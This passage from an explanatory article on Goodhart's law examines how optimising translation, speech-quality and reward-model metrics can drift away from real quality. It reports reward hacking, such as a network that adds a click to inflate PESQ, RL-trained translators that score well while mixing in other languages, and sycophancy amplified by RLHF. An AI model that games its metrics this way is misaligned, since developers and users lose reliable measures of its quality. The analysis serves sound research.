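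They then checked which metrics best matched the human judges in comparisons between the Tower entry and its competitors, across 11 language pairs. The measure was soft pairwise accuracy, which rewards a metric for preferring the same systems as people do, with similar confidence. COMET scored 0.828, although it had chosen the Tower translations. MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET scored between 0.820 and 0.822. Against strong competitors COMET's lead over them was slightly larger. So replacing the compromised metric with another neural one gained nothing. The less closely related chrF scored only 0.596, presumably because it is a much cruder measure of quality. (The study also proposes a correction, MintAdjust, which re-estimates the COMET score from several other metrics.)

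### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The practical consequence was visible in the 2024 competition, where Pombal and colleagues report that the automatic ranking put the Tower entry first in every language pair but the human ranking did not.

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the organisers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that their automatic ranking, AutoRank, might favour systems that had used similar metrics in training or to choose their outputs. AutoRank puts five metrics on a common scale and averages them with equal weights. Three are neural metrics (xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi), and two are language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, prompted to act as judges. The organisers included the judges partly to reduce the bias, but some participants had already used the same judging method as a training reward.

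*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later reported the human results. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small system with 7 billion parameters, came first in AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. The human judges placed it first, or statistically tied for first, in only two. The selected results below include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the judges rated best overall, for comparison. Human scores run from 0 to 100, an AutoRank of 1 is best, and the human ranks count the reference translation as a competitor.

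| English to | Shy: AutoRank | Shy: human score | Shy: human rank | Gemini: AutoRank | Gemini: human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.0 | 78.7 | 1–4 | 4.4 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 | 2 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 5 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 8–12 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 11–16 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from Shy's training, which used a larger version of xCOMET and a language-model judge as rewards. This is plausible, but nobody ran the same system without those rewards, so we can't tell from the competition how much they contributed. Shy was still the best system in 10 language pairs among those that met the competition's limits on model size and training data, and people ranked it second in Czech and Russian, ahead of much larger models. Training on the metrics could have improved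 Shy's translations but raised its scores by more than the improvement warranted.

Egyptian Arabic is the extreme case. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and Kocmi and colleagues note that metrics without a reference usually aren't given the target language. The individual metrics disagreed about Shy, but the average hid this. In the preliminary results, Shy led clearly on xCOMET, with 0.388 against 0.345 for the runner-up, and also led on MetricX. But both judges scored Gemini and GPT-4.1 higher than Shy, by more than 9 points when GPT-4.1 was the judge. The judges weren't reliable either, since Command A gave its highest score to Algharb, a system that people also scored at 3.2.

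The metrics often disagreed on single paragraphs throughout the competition. For each paragraph and each metric, Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems into ten groups from worst to best. In 24% of cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least six groups apart. The researchers looked for a consistent pattern, such as metrics rewarding text copied from the source, but found none.

### Speech enhancement

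Speech enhancement systems remove noise from recordings of speech. The field's best-known metric is Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ), which compares a processed recording with the clean original and predicts the average rating listeners would give it, from 1 to 5. A standards body adopted PESQ in 2001 for testing telephone networks and replaced it with POLQA in 2011, but researchers still use PESQ to compare enhancement systems.

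De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, set out to show what happens when a system optimises for PESQ alone. A neural network can't train through some of the steps in PESQ, so they used a slightly modified version that allows this. They trained one network, named the PESQetarian, to maximise the modified version, and another copy to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean recording. They kept the checkpoints with the best PESQ on separate validation data.

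The PESQetarian reached a PESQ of 3.82 on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard test set, which would have been state of the art at the time. The unprocessed noisy recordings scored 1.97, and the network trained on squared error scored 2.78. On almost every other metric, the PESQetarian did worse than the noisy recordings. POLQA fell from 3.11 to 1.46, and the signal-to-distortion ratio, which compares the strength of the speech with that of everything else in the recording, fell from 8.4 to −19.8 decibels, but an intelligibility measure rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

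Ten audio experts then rated ten recordings without knowing which system had produced each version. They rated the PESQetarian lowest, below the unprocessed noisy recordings, probably because it added high-pitched artefacts. They rated the network trained on squared error highest of the three networks they heard.

The third was trained to raise PESQ while making the distortion as bad as possible, and it learned to add a very loud click at the start of the recording. De Oliveira and colleagues found that the click interferes with how PESQ adjusts two recordings to the same loudness before comparing them. PESQ misjudges the loudness of the processed recording and then seriously underestimates how much it differs from the original. PESQ doesn't detect the click itself because the next step multiplies the first sample of the recording by zero. Replacing only that sample in each noisy recording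 with the value 666 raised PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard in June 2024.

The 2024 study deliberately tested an extreme case, since developers normally combine PESQ with other training objectives. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, a September 2026 follow-up by de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, tested this more realistic combination on two existing systems. For SB-SGMSE+, which gradually transforms noisy speech into clean speech, they trained three versions, giving PESQ no weight, a moderate weight or a high weight. For SEMamba, they trained versions with and without a second network that learns to predict PESQ and rewards the system for a high prediction. They tested all the versions on VoiceBank-DEMAND, which matches the training data, and on EARS-WHAM, which is harder and does not match it.

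These are SB-SGMSE+'s results on the matched data:

| Metric | Noisy input | No PESQ | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| COVL (overall quality) | 2.74 | 3.53 | 4.21 | 4.33 |
| POLQA | 3.23 | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
| DistillMOS | 3.64 | 3.90 | 3.78 | 3.73 |
| Signal-to-distortion ratio (dB) | 8.44 | 19.43 | 13.21 | 7.70 |
| Words recognised correctly | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

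The rise in COVL seems to confirm the gain in PESQ, but COVL is a composite score that includes PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounts for 91% of the variance in COVL, and for 59% and 69% in two similar composites. Papers often report all three next to PESQ, so four rising scores may provide little more information than one. POLQA scores, which come from a separate metric with a similar design, were highest at the moderate weight. Scores from DistillMOS, a neural metric that needs no clean original, were highest for the version without PESQ.

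SEMamba's results depended on the test data. On the matched set, the extra reward raised PESQ slightly, from 3.35 to 3.42, and barely changed most other metrics. On EARS-WHAM, PESQ itself fell from 2.21 to 2.16, and the signal-to-distortion ratio fell from 12.1 to 10.0 decibels. The reward was based on the second network's prediction of PESQ, which is itself an estimate of perceived speech quality. That network had been trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND, and its predictions were much less accurate on the new recordings.

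In the listening test, twelve audio experts in a soundproofed booth chose the better-sounding recording from each pair, again without knowing which system was which. They preferred the versions without PESQ. For SB-SGMSE+, a statistical model fitted to their choices implies that the version without PESQ would beat the moderate weight about 59% of the time and the high weight about 85% of the time. For SEMamba, the preference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The preference was clear on the unfamiliar recordings, but on the matched data the listeners were nearly indifferent between no PESQ and a moderate weight, and between the two SEMamba versions. A moderate amount of PESQ therefore did little harm under familiar conditions, but the listeners' choices showed no sign that it helped, even where the PESQ score rose by 0.65 points.

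### What decides whether the other metrics rise or fall

The effect on other metrics depends partly on how much obvious improvement is left to find. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models of five sizes sample up to 1,024 translations of each sentence, and kept the one that CometKiwi scored highest. Averaged over six widely spoken language pairs, the neural metrics were still rising at 1,024 candidates. The lexical metrics, BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF), rose up to about 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. The COMET experiment did not show this initial rise, and the difference may be due to the baseline, which here was a single random translation.

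Four bilingual annotators scored English to Japanese translations from 0 to 100, and choosing from 1,024 candidates raised the average score at every model size. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, went from 45.7 to 62.2, and the largest, with 72 billion, from 69.4 to 74.6. The test covered only 50 passages per model, but the consistency of the gains suggests they are real. BLEU scores did not reflect much of this improvement. They were lower for small models with many candidates than for larger models with one, although the annotators generally preferred the small models' chosen translations.

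The effect on other metrics also depends on whether the system can produce outputs with faults that the optimised metric misses. In English to Icelandic, which the Qwen models handle badly, the same procedure significantly lowered BLEU and chrF++ for every model except the largest, even as all the neural metrics rose. Tan and colleagues found that the chosen translations often mixed in other languages such as Chinese, which the neural metrics failed to penalise. The falling lexical scores reflected a real fault in Icelandic but had missed a real gain in Japanese, and nobody could have told the two cases apart from the scores alone. Neural metrics do penalise some wrong-language output, though. When Kocmi and colleagues gave CometKiwi untranslated source text, the text scored 0.23, against 0.55 for reference translations.

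Training a model on a metric can exploit that metric further than using it to select among outputs. Tan and colleagues also reproduced a method that trains Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning, with a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward. On English to Chinese, the 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 22.9 on BLEU, compared with 30.4 for a single translation from the original model. It also did worse on the other four held-out metrics. Choosing the best of eight translations from the original model improved all five. With 7 billion parameters, training raised the three neural metrics, but BLEU fell from 35.2 to 27.8. A faulty reproduction could explain some of this, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

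Other training objectives can rule out many of the exploits. The PESQetarian, trained only to maximise PESQ, scored 3.82 on PESQ and 1.46 on POLQA. On the same test set, the high-weight version of SB-SGMSE+, which was also trained to reproduce the clean speech, scored 3.73 on PESQ and 4.22 on POLQA. A developer who looked only at PESQ would have picked the PESQetarian. The two networks differ in other ways too, so the gap in POLQA may not be due only to the training objectives.

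## Why does optimisation pull correlated metrics apart?

Raising one metric in the translation and speech experiments sometimes raised the others and sometimes lowered them. Three mechanisms can produce these results. Selecting on the target metric does the least harm, because a correlated second metric still improves, though by less. A shared budget does more harm, because raising the target metric then lowers the second. Errors in the target metric can do the most harm, because a strong optimiser may find outputs that score well for reasons unrelated to quality.

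### Selection

Suppose that two metrics both follow a bell curve across a pool of candidates, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.6. A developer draws 100 candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score on Metric 1. On average, this candidate will score 2.51 on Metric 1 and 0.6 × 2.51 ≈ 1.50 on Metric 2. Both scores are above the mean, but they differ by about one standard deviation. With 1,000 candidates, the expected scores are 3.24 and 1.94, and the gap grows to 1.30.

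The developer could instead select on the average of the two metrics. If ρ is their correlation, the expected score on each metric is then √((1 + ρ)/2) × 2.51.

| Correlation | Select on Metric 1: Metric 1 | Select on Metric 1: Metric 2 | Select on the average: each metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 2.24 |
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 1.77 |
| −0.6 | 2.51 | −1.50 | 1.12 |

With a correlation of 0.6, selecting on the average instead of Metric 1 alone lowers Metric 1 by 0.27 and raises Metric 2 by 0.74, which most developers would accept. With a correlation of −0.6, selecting on Metric 1 alone makes Metric 2 much worse than a random pick would. Selecting on the average still improves both metrics, because a few of the 100 candidates are good at both, but the gain on Metric 1 shrinks by more than half.

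Selection also weakens the correlation among the candidates it keeps. Among the top 1% on Metric 1, the correlation between the two metrics is only 0.23, because these candidates hardly differ on Metric 1. Someone who looks only at the best systems may therefore conclude that the metrics are barely related.

How much optimising one metric improves another depends on how correlated they are among the candidates the developer is choosing between. In the earlier example, each benchmark score is a model's general ability plus a strength or weakness specific to that benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores are closely correlated across all the models but uncorrelated among models with the same general ability. A developer who picks the best of 100 equally able models on one benchmark gains about 12.5 points on that benchmark and, on average, nothing on the other.

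Similar reasoning applies to training. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats both best-of-n selection and an idealised form of this training as ways of reweighting outputs towards high reward. Light reweighting makes a property of the outputs more common if it is positively correlated with reward, but under strong reweighting, a few rare outputs with extremely high rewards can dominate the result and reverse the shift.

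### A shared budget

A developer who is changing a system, rather than choosing among finished candidates, has to divide training time or model capacity among different qualities, and giving more to one can leave less for another.

Suppose two qualities, x and y, share one unit of some resource, so that x + y = 1, and the system's value is √x + √y. The square roots mean that a little of each quality is worth more than a lot of one. An even split gives the highest value, √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. A developer who measures and maximises only x ends up with x = 1, y = 0 and a value of 1. Most of the loss comes as x approaches 1. Raising x from 0.5 to 0.8 only lowers the value to 1.34, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers the value from 1.26 to 1. If the developer had started at x = 0.1, the value would first have risen from 1.26 to 1.41, and the metric would have seemed to track the value well.

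Someone comparing finished systems might never notice this trade-off. If three developers have budgets of 1, 2 and 4 units and each splits its budget evenly between x and y, the system with more x always has more y, and the correlation is perfect, even though raising x by one unit within any of these budgets lowers y by one unit.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources make some combinations impossible, and each attribute has a minimum. The person gives an AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps improving the proxy as far as it can. The model assumes nothing else about how the system optimises.

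If the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower one of them further and use the freed resources for something in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be a disaster. The outcome becomes arbitrarily bad if two further conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any chosen level of value, the possible states at least that good form a compact set.) Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. The square-root example doesn't meet the second condition because y can't go below 0, which keeps the value from falling below 1.

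Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. If no attribute can go below zero, maximising only revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero. The total may rise at first, but it ends at about 14.1, lower than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that users eventually lose out whichever pair of attributes the designer puts in the proxy.

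Their result applies only when the budget is tight, so it doesn't cover cases like the translation filtering, where there were obvious faults to remove. We also can't tell from the theorem how soon the harm starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the system must leave the attributes missing from the proxy unchanged, though this is hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

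Economists had studied a related problem when setting pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure, usually with some noise. The worker dislikes risk and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. In the main version of the model, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so the tasks compete for the worker's attention. Unlike most earlier models, this one assumes that the worker will do some work without a bonus and is happy to divide it as the employer asks.

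Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home renovation. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. They prove that the best bonus for finishing on time is then zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Any positive bonus would draw all of the contractor's effort into speed, whereas a contractor on a fixed wage will divide it as the owner wishes.

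Zero isn't always best when the tasks compete less directly. Suppose the employer can measure the first task exactly and can't measure the second at all, and the worker puts some effort into both. The model then gives

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × s,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is the effort that the unmeasured task loses for each extra unit on the measured one. If both values are 1 and s is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If work on the measured task instead makes the other easier, so that effort on the other rises by 0.5, s is −0.5 and the best bonus is 1.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to teachers' pay. Whether to reward test scores depends partly on whether teaching basic skills competes with teaching higher-order thinking or supports it.

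The comparison with AI training is loose, since a training algorithm has no private costs or dislike of risk. The closest equivalent to work people do without a bonus is probably whatever a model does well before anyone trains it on the metric. On this reading, light optimisation corresponds to a small bonus, and is better than heavy optimisation when the metric leaves out something important that competes with what it measures.

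### Errors in the metric

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a metric and its goal. Several can happen at once.

- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing a high score also means choosing lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as the goal and both follow a bell curve, a system that scores 3 points above average on the metric will be only 1.5 points above average on the goal. This is the selection example again, with the goal as the second metric, and no imperfect metric escapes it.
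- Extremal: the metric tracked the goal among the cases people had checked, but optimisation leads to very different cases. The metric may have been too simple to begin with, or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument can measure.
- Causal: an intervention raises the metric without going through whatever linked it to the goal. If a teacher coaches pupils in general test-taking, their scores may rise on two different tests, but the correlation between the tests will probably fall, because a skill that both tests shared no longer varies as it did. A teacher who simply alters the grades is a cruder example.
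- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the metric. In an often-told story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Noise that follows a bell curve and is independent of the goal can't make the goal fall, since a higher score still indicates a higher goal on average. A rare fault can. Suppose the goal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the metric measures it perfectly except in one output out of 1,000. Those outputs contain a fault that adds 10 points to the metric and nothing to the goal. Best-of-n selection then gives these results:

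| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the fault | Expected goal of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.50 |

With 100 candidates, the fault usually doesn't appear and the metric works well. With 3,000, it almost always appears, and a faulty output gets the top score even if it is otherwise mediocre. With 10,000, there are about ten faulty outputs, the best of them is selected, and performance on the goal starts to recover. A developer who had validated the metric on a few hundred outputs would probably not have seen the fault. The click that inflated scores on the speech metric PESQ was broadly this kind of error, although the network learned to produce it through training.

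Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the possible outcomes more formally. They write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the error, keep only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and let m grow as far as it can. They distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as m grows |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The metric stays positively correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
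| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The outcome depends partly on how often extreme values occur. They are very rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and much more common in a heavy-tailed one. If the goal has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent output. Earlier work had shown that this leads to weak Goodhart when the error is independent of the goal, and that a heavier tail makes it worse.

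Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. When the goal and the error jointly follow a bell curve, with variances a and b and covariance c, they find that

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

for large m, provided that a is greater than b. This condition guarantees that the metric and the goal are positively correlated before anyone optimises. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and no covariance, the goal rises by about 0.67 for each point on the threshold. A covariance of 0.3 lowers this to 0.62 and a covariance of −0.3 raises it to 0.78, because the goal then has to be higher still to make up for an error that tends to be low. The outcome is benign in all three cases, so a vanishing correlation among top-scoring systems doesn't by itself show that the metric has stopped working.

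Dependence between the error and the goal does far more harm in their heavy-tailed example. They construct an error that tends to be large when the goal is low, and the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, as the threshold rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold may cut the expected goal to a quarter with a heavier tail, or to an eighth with a lighter one. This single constructed case proves that strong Goodhart is possible, but not that it is common.

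Definitions based on unlimited optimisation can also mislead about practical amounts of optimisation. The rare-fault example counts as "no Goodhart" because at very high thresholds every remaining output has the same fault, so the metric again ranks them perfectly. But as the number of candidates rises from 100 to 3,000, the goal loses more than half its gain.

The tails of the reward's error also affect a common safeguard. During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the probabilities of its outputs change. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that loosening this penalty can improve performance on the true goal without limit if the error has a light tail. If the error has a heavy tail, some models can earn arbitrarily high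 rewards while being no better than the original. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

### When does the goal start to fall?

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90% of these pairs, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

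They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. For best-of-n selection, they calculated the divergence as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 3.6 for 100 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. (According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), this is an upper bound.) They fitted the following curves to the gain in gold score, R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
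- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βe^(α/β − 1).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, with a gain of 1.25. The gain is still 1.16 at 60,000 candidates and doesn't fall to zero until about 200 billion. With coefficients like these, generating too many candidates wastes computing power long before it does much harm. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its initial state than best-of-n does.

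Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it held up when they then tested it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. Penalising KL divergence during training raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the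 same KL limit allows different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that α mostly reflects regressional Goodhart and β mostly extremal Goodhart. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment's main weakness is that a gold reward model stands in for human judgement. Reward models tend to be correlated with one another, so a proxy may match the gold model more closely than it would match people.

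Later work has found the same pattern without a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where researchers can check answers directly, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n selection rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. With a more cautious selection rule, accuracy kept rising over the range tested.

An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. All of its scores are wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also describes a prompt search in which one change raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, while the model's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

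*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true reward may change under optimisation: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The English-to-Japanese translations chosen from 1,024 candidates fit the first pattern as far as the experiment went, since annotators preferred them to single translations. The paper states a theorem that, under common conditions, the curve for best-of-n turns at most once. The rare-fault example turns twice, so the theorem seems to need a further condition on how the true reward varies with the proxy. The paper also gives a method for finding the turning point, which requires outputs with both true and proxy scores.

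Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that the expected gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. The part with K closely matches the selection example. The expected best of n draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n), and the KL divergence grows roughly as ln n, so the gain grows roughly as √(2K). The part with M sets a limit that more optimisation can't overcome. This limit rises slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

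Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But the fit was not significantly better statistically than that of ln M without the square root, which explained 99.0%. For the two larger proxies, the square-root form fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. The trend also held when they added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

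The formula gives a ceiling, so it explains why gains slow and stop but not why the true reward then falls. It suggests that a developer should allow more KL divergence only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences. They also approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting samples from the original model, which can't reveal faults that only further training would produce.

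## What does optimising a weighted sum of conflicting metrics produce?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a single metric can multiply each metric by a weight, add up the results and optimise the total. This is the simplest form of scalarisation, which means turning several objectives into one number so that an ordinary optimiser can raise it. For two metrics M₁ and M₂, the total is

S = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂.

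If both weights are positive, the system with the highest total is always on the Pareto front. But setting the weights gives the developer less control over which system is chosen than it might seem. Some systems on the front don't have the highest total under any weights, and a metric with a large weight may still have almost no influence on the choice.

### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose system X scores 1 on Metric 1 and 0 on Metric 2, system Y scores 0.4 on both, and system Z scores 0 on Metric 1 and 1 on Metric 2. Neither X nor Z dominates Y, because each scores lower than Y on one metric. If Metric 1 has weight w and Metric 2 has weight 1 − w, then X's total is w, Z's is 1 − w, and Y's is always 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so Y never has the highest total. A developer who tried a hundred different weights would get X for some and Z for the rest, and might conclude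 that no compromise exists.

A plot with one metric on each axis shows why. Systems with equal totals lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the total moves this line outwards until it touches only the last system. Y lies below the line from X to Z, so the moving line always passes Y while X or Z is still ahead of it. If Y had scored 0.6 on both metrics, it would lie above the line from X to Z and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Maximising a weighted sum can therefore find systems where the front bulges outwards but not where it bends inwards.

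This may not matter if the developer only cares about averages. Using X for half of all requests and Z for the other half gives an average of 0.5 on both metrics, which is better than Y. A language model samples its answers at random, so it can behave like such a mixture. But if the model gives short, wrong answers half the time and long, correct ones the other half, no user gets an answer that is both short and correct.

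Researchers often trace a front by training one model for each weight. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, did this for summaries of online posts. They trained each model to maximise a reward model's score minus α times the summary's length in tokens (words or parts of words). The model trained without a length penalty scored 5.64 on the reward model and wrote 95 tokens on average. The one trained with α = 0.005 scored 4.68 and wrote 50.

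α makes each token saved worth 0.005 points, but the second model lost about 0.021 points for each token it saved, roughly four times as much. The model trained without a penalty would therefore have scored higher on the penalised total (5.16 against 4.43). Differences in other training settings may explain this, but it shows that a weight doesn't reliably predict how much of one metric a trained model will lose for a gain in another.

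Rita and colleagues also trained the model without α, to match the scores of good example summaries rather than maximise any score. The examples averaged 4.14 points and 40 tokens, and the model reached 4.23 points and 39 tokens. With this method, a developer who has suitable examples can use them to choose a point on the front.

### Weights are not priorities

Suppose a developer adds two uncorrelated metrics with equal weights. Across the candidates, Metric 1 has a standard deviation of 2 points and Metric 2 has a standard deviation of 20. The variances are therefore 4 and 400, so Metric 2 accounts for 400/404, or 99%, of the variance in the total. If both metrics follow a bell curve, the candidate with the highest total out of 100 will typically be about 50 points above the mean on Metric 2 but only half a point above it on Metric 1, or 2.5 and 0.25 standard deviations. The developer meant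 to treat the metrics equally, but has selected almost entirely on Metric 2.

Giving Metric 1 80% of the weight raises its share of the variance to only 14%. Its share reaches half when its weight is ten times Metric 2's. The usual remedy is to standardise the metrics before adding them, by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The best of 100 then gains 1.77 standard deviations on each metric, or about 3.5 points on Metric 1 and 35 on Metric 2.

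Standardising gives the metrics equal influence, which isn't always what the developer wants. If the candidates differ little on Metric 1 because they are all good at it, standardising magnifies differences that are trivial or just noise. The standard deviations also depend on the candidates, so they change as training changes the system, and weights that balanced the metrics at the start may not balance them later.

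### The product, the minimum and the Chebyshev rule

Other rules for combining scores can select the compromise that the weighted sum misses:

| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Average | Product | Minimum | Largest shortfall from 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column uses the Chebyshev rule, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. The developer sets a target t for each metric, calculates how far each system falls short of it, and picks the system whose largest shortfall is smallest. The weighted version minimises

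max( w₁(t₁ − M₁), w₂(t₂ − M₂) ).

With both targets at 1, Y wins whenever Metric 1 has between 37.5% and 62.5% of the weight. X wins above that range and Z below it.

The weighted Chebyshev rule can select any system on the front. If each target is above every system's score and each metric's weight is 1 divided by the chosen system's shortfall, all of that system's weighted shortfalls equal 1. Another system could match this only by scoring at least as high on every metric. Because the chosen system is on the front, only a system with identical scores can do that.

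The rules differ mainly in which losses on one metric a gain on the other can offset. In a weighted sum, points trade at a fixed rate, so a large enough gain on one metric makes up for losing all of the other. In a product, doubling one score makes up for halving the other. The lower a score is, the larger the gain needed on the other metric to offset losing a point, and no gain can offset a zero. The product can still favour lopsided systems. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.18, which beats Y's 0.16. Changing a metric's scale from 0–1 to 0–100 doesn't affect the product's ranking, but shifting its zero point can. The product also makes no sense for negative scores, because two of them multiply to a positive number.

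The minimum allows no trade between metrics, because improving the better one doesn't raise the combined score. Y therefore ties with a system that scores 0.4 and 1, even though that system dominates it. The Chebyshev rule has the same weakness, but its weights and targets let the developer decide which shortfall counts as the largest. Both rules need metrics on comparable scales, since otherwise the metric with the lowest numbers will always be the minimum.

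### Adding a metric to stop an exploit

Developers were training on weighted sums well before modern language models. In image captioning, a model writes a one-sentence description of a photograph, and most older metrics compare the description's words with captions written by people. A newer metric, SPICE, turns each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, and compares the graphs. Earlier research found that SPICE was the only metric that correlated strongly with human ratings, so it seemed an obvious choice for training.

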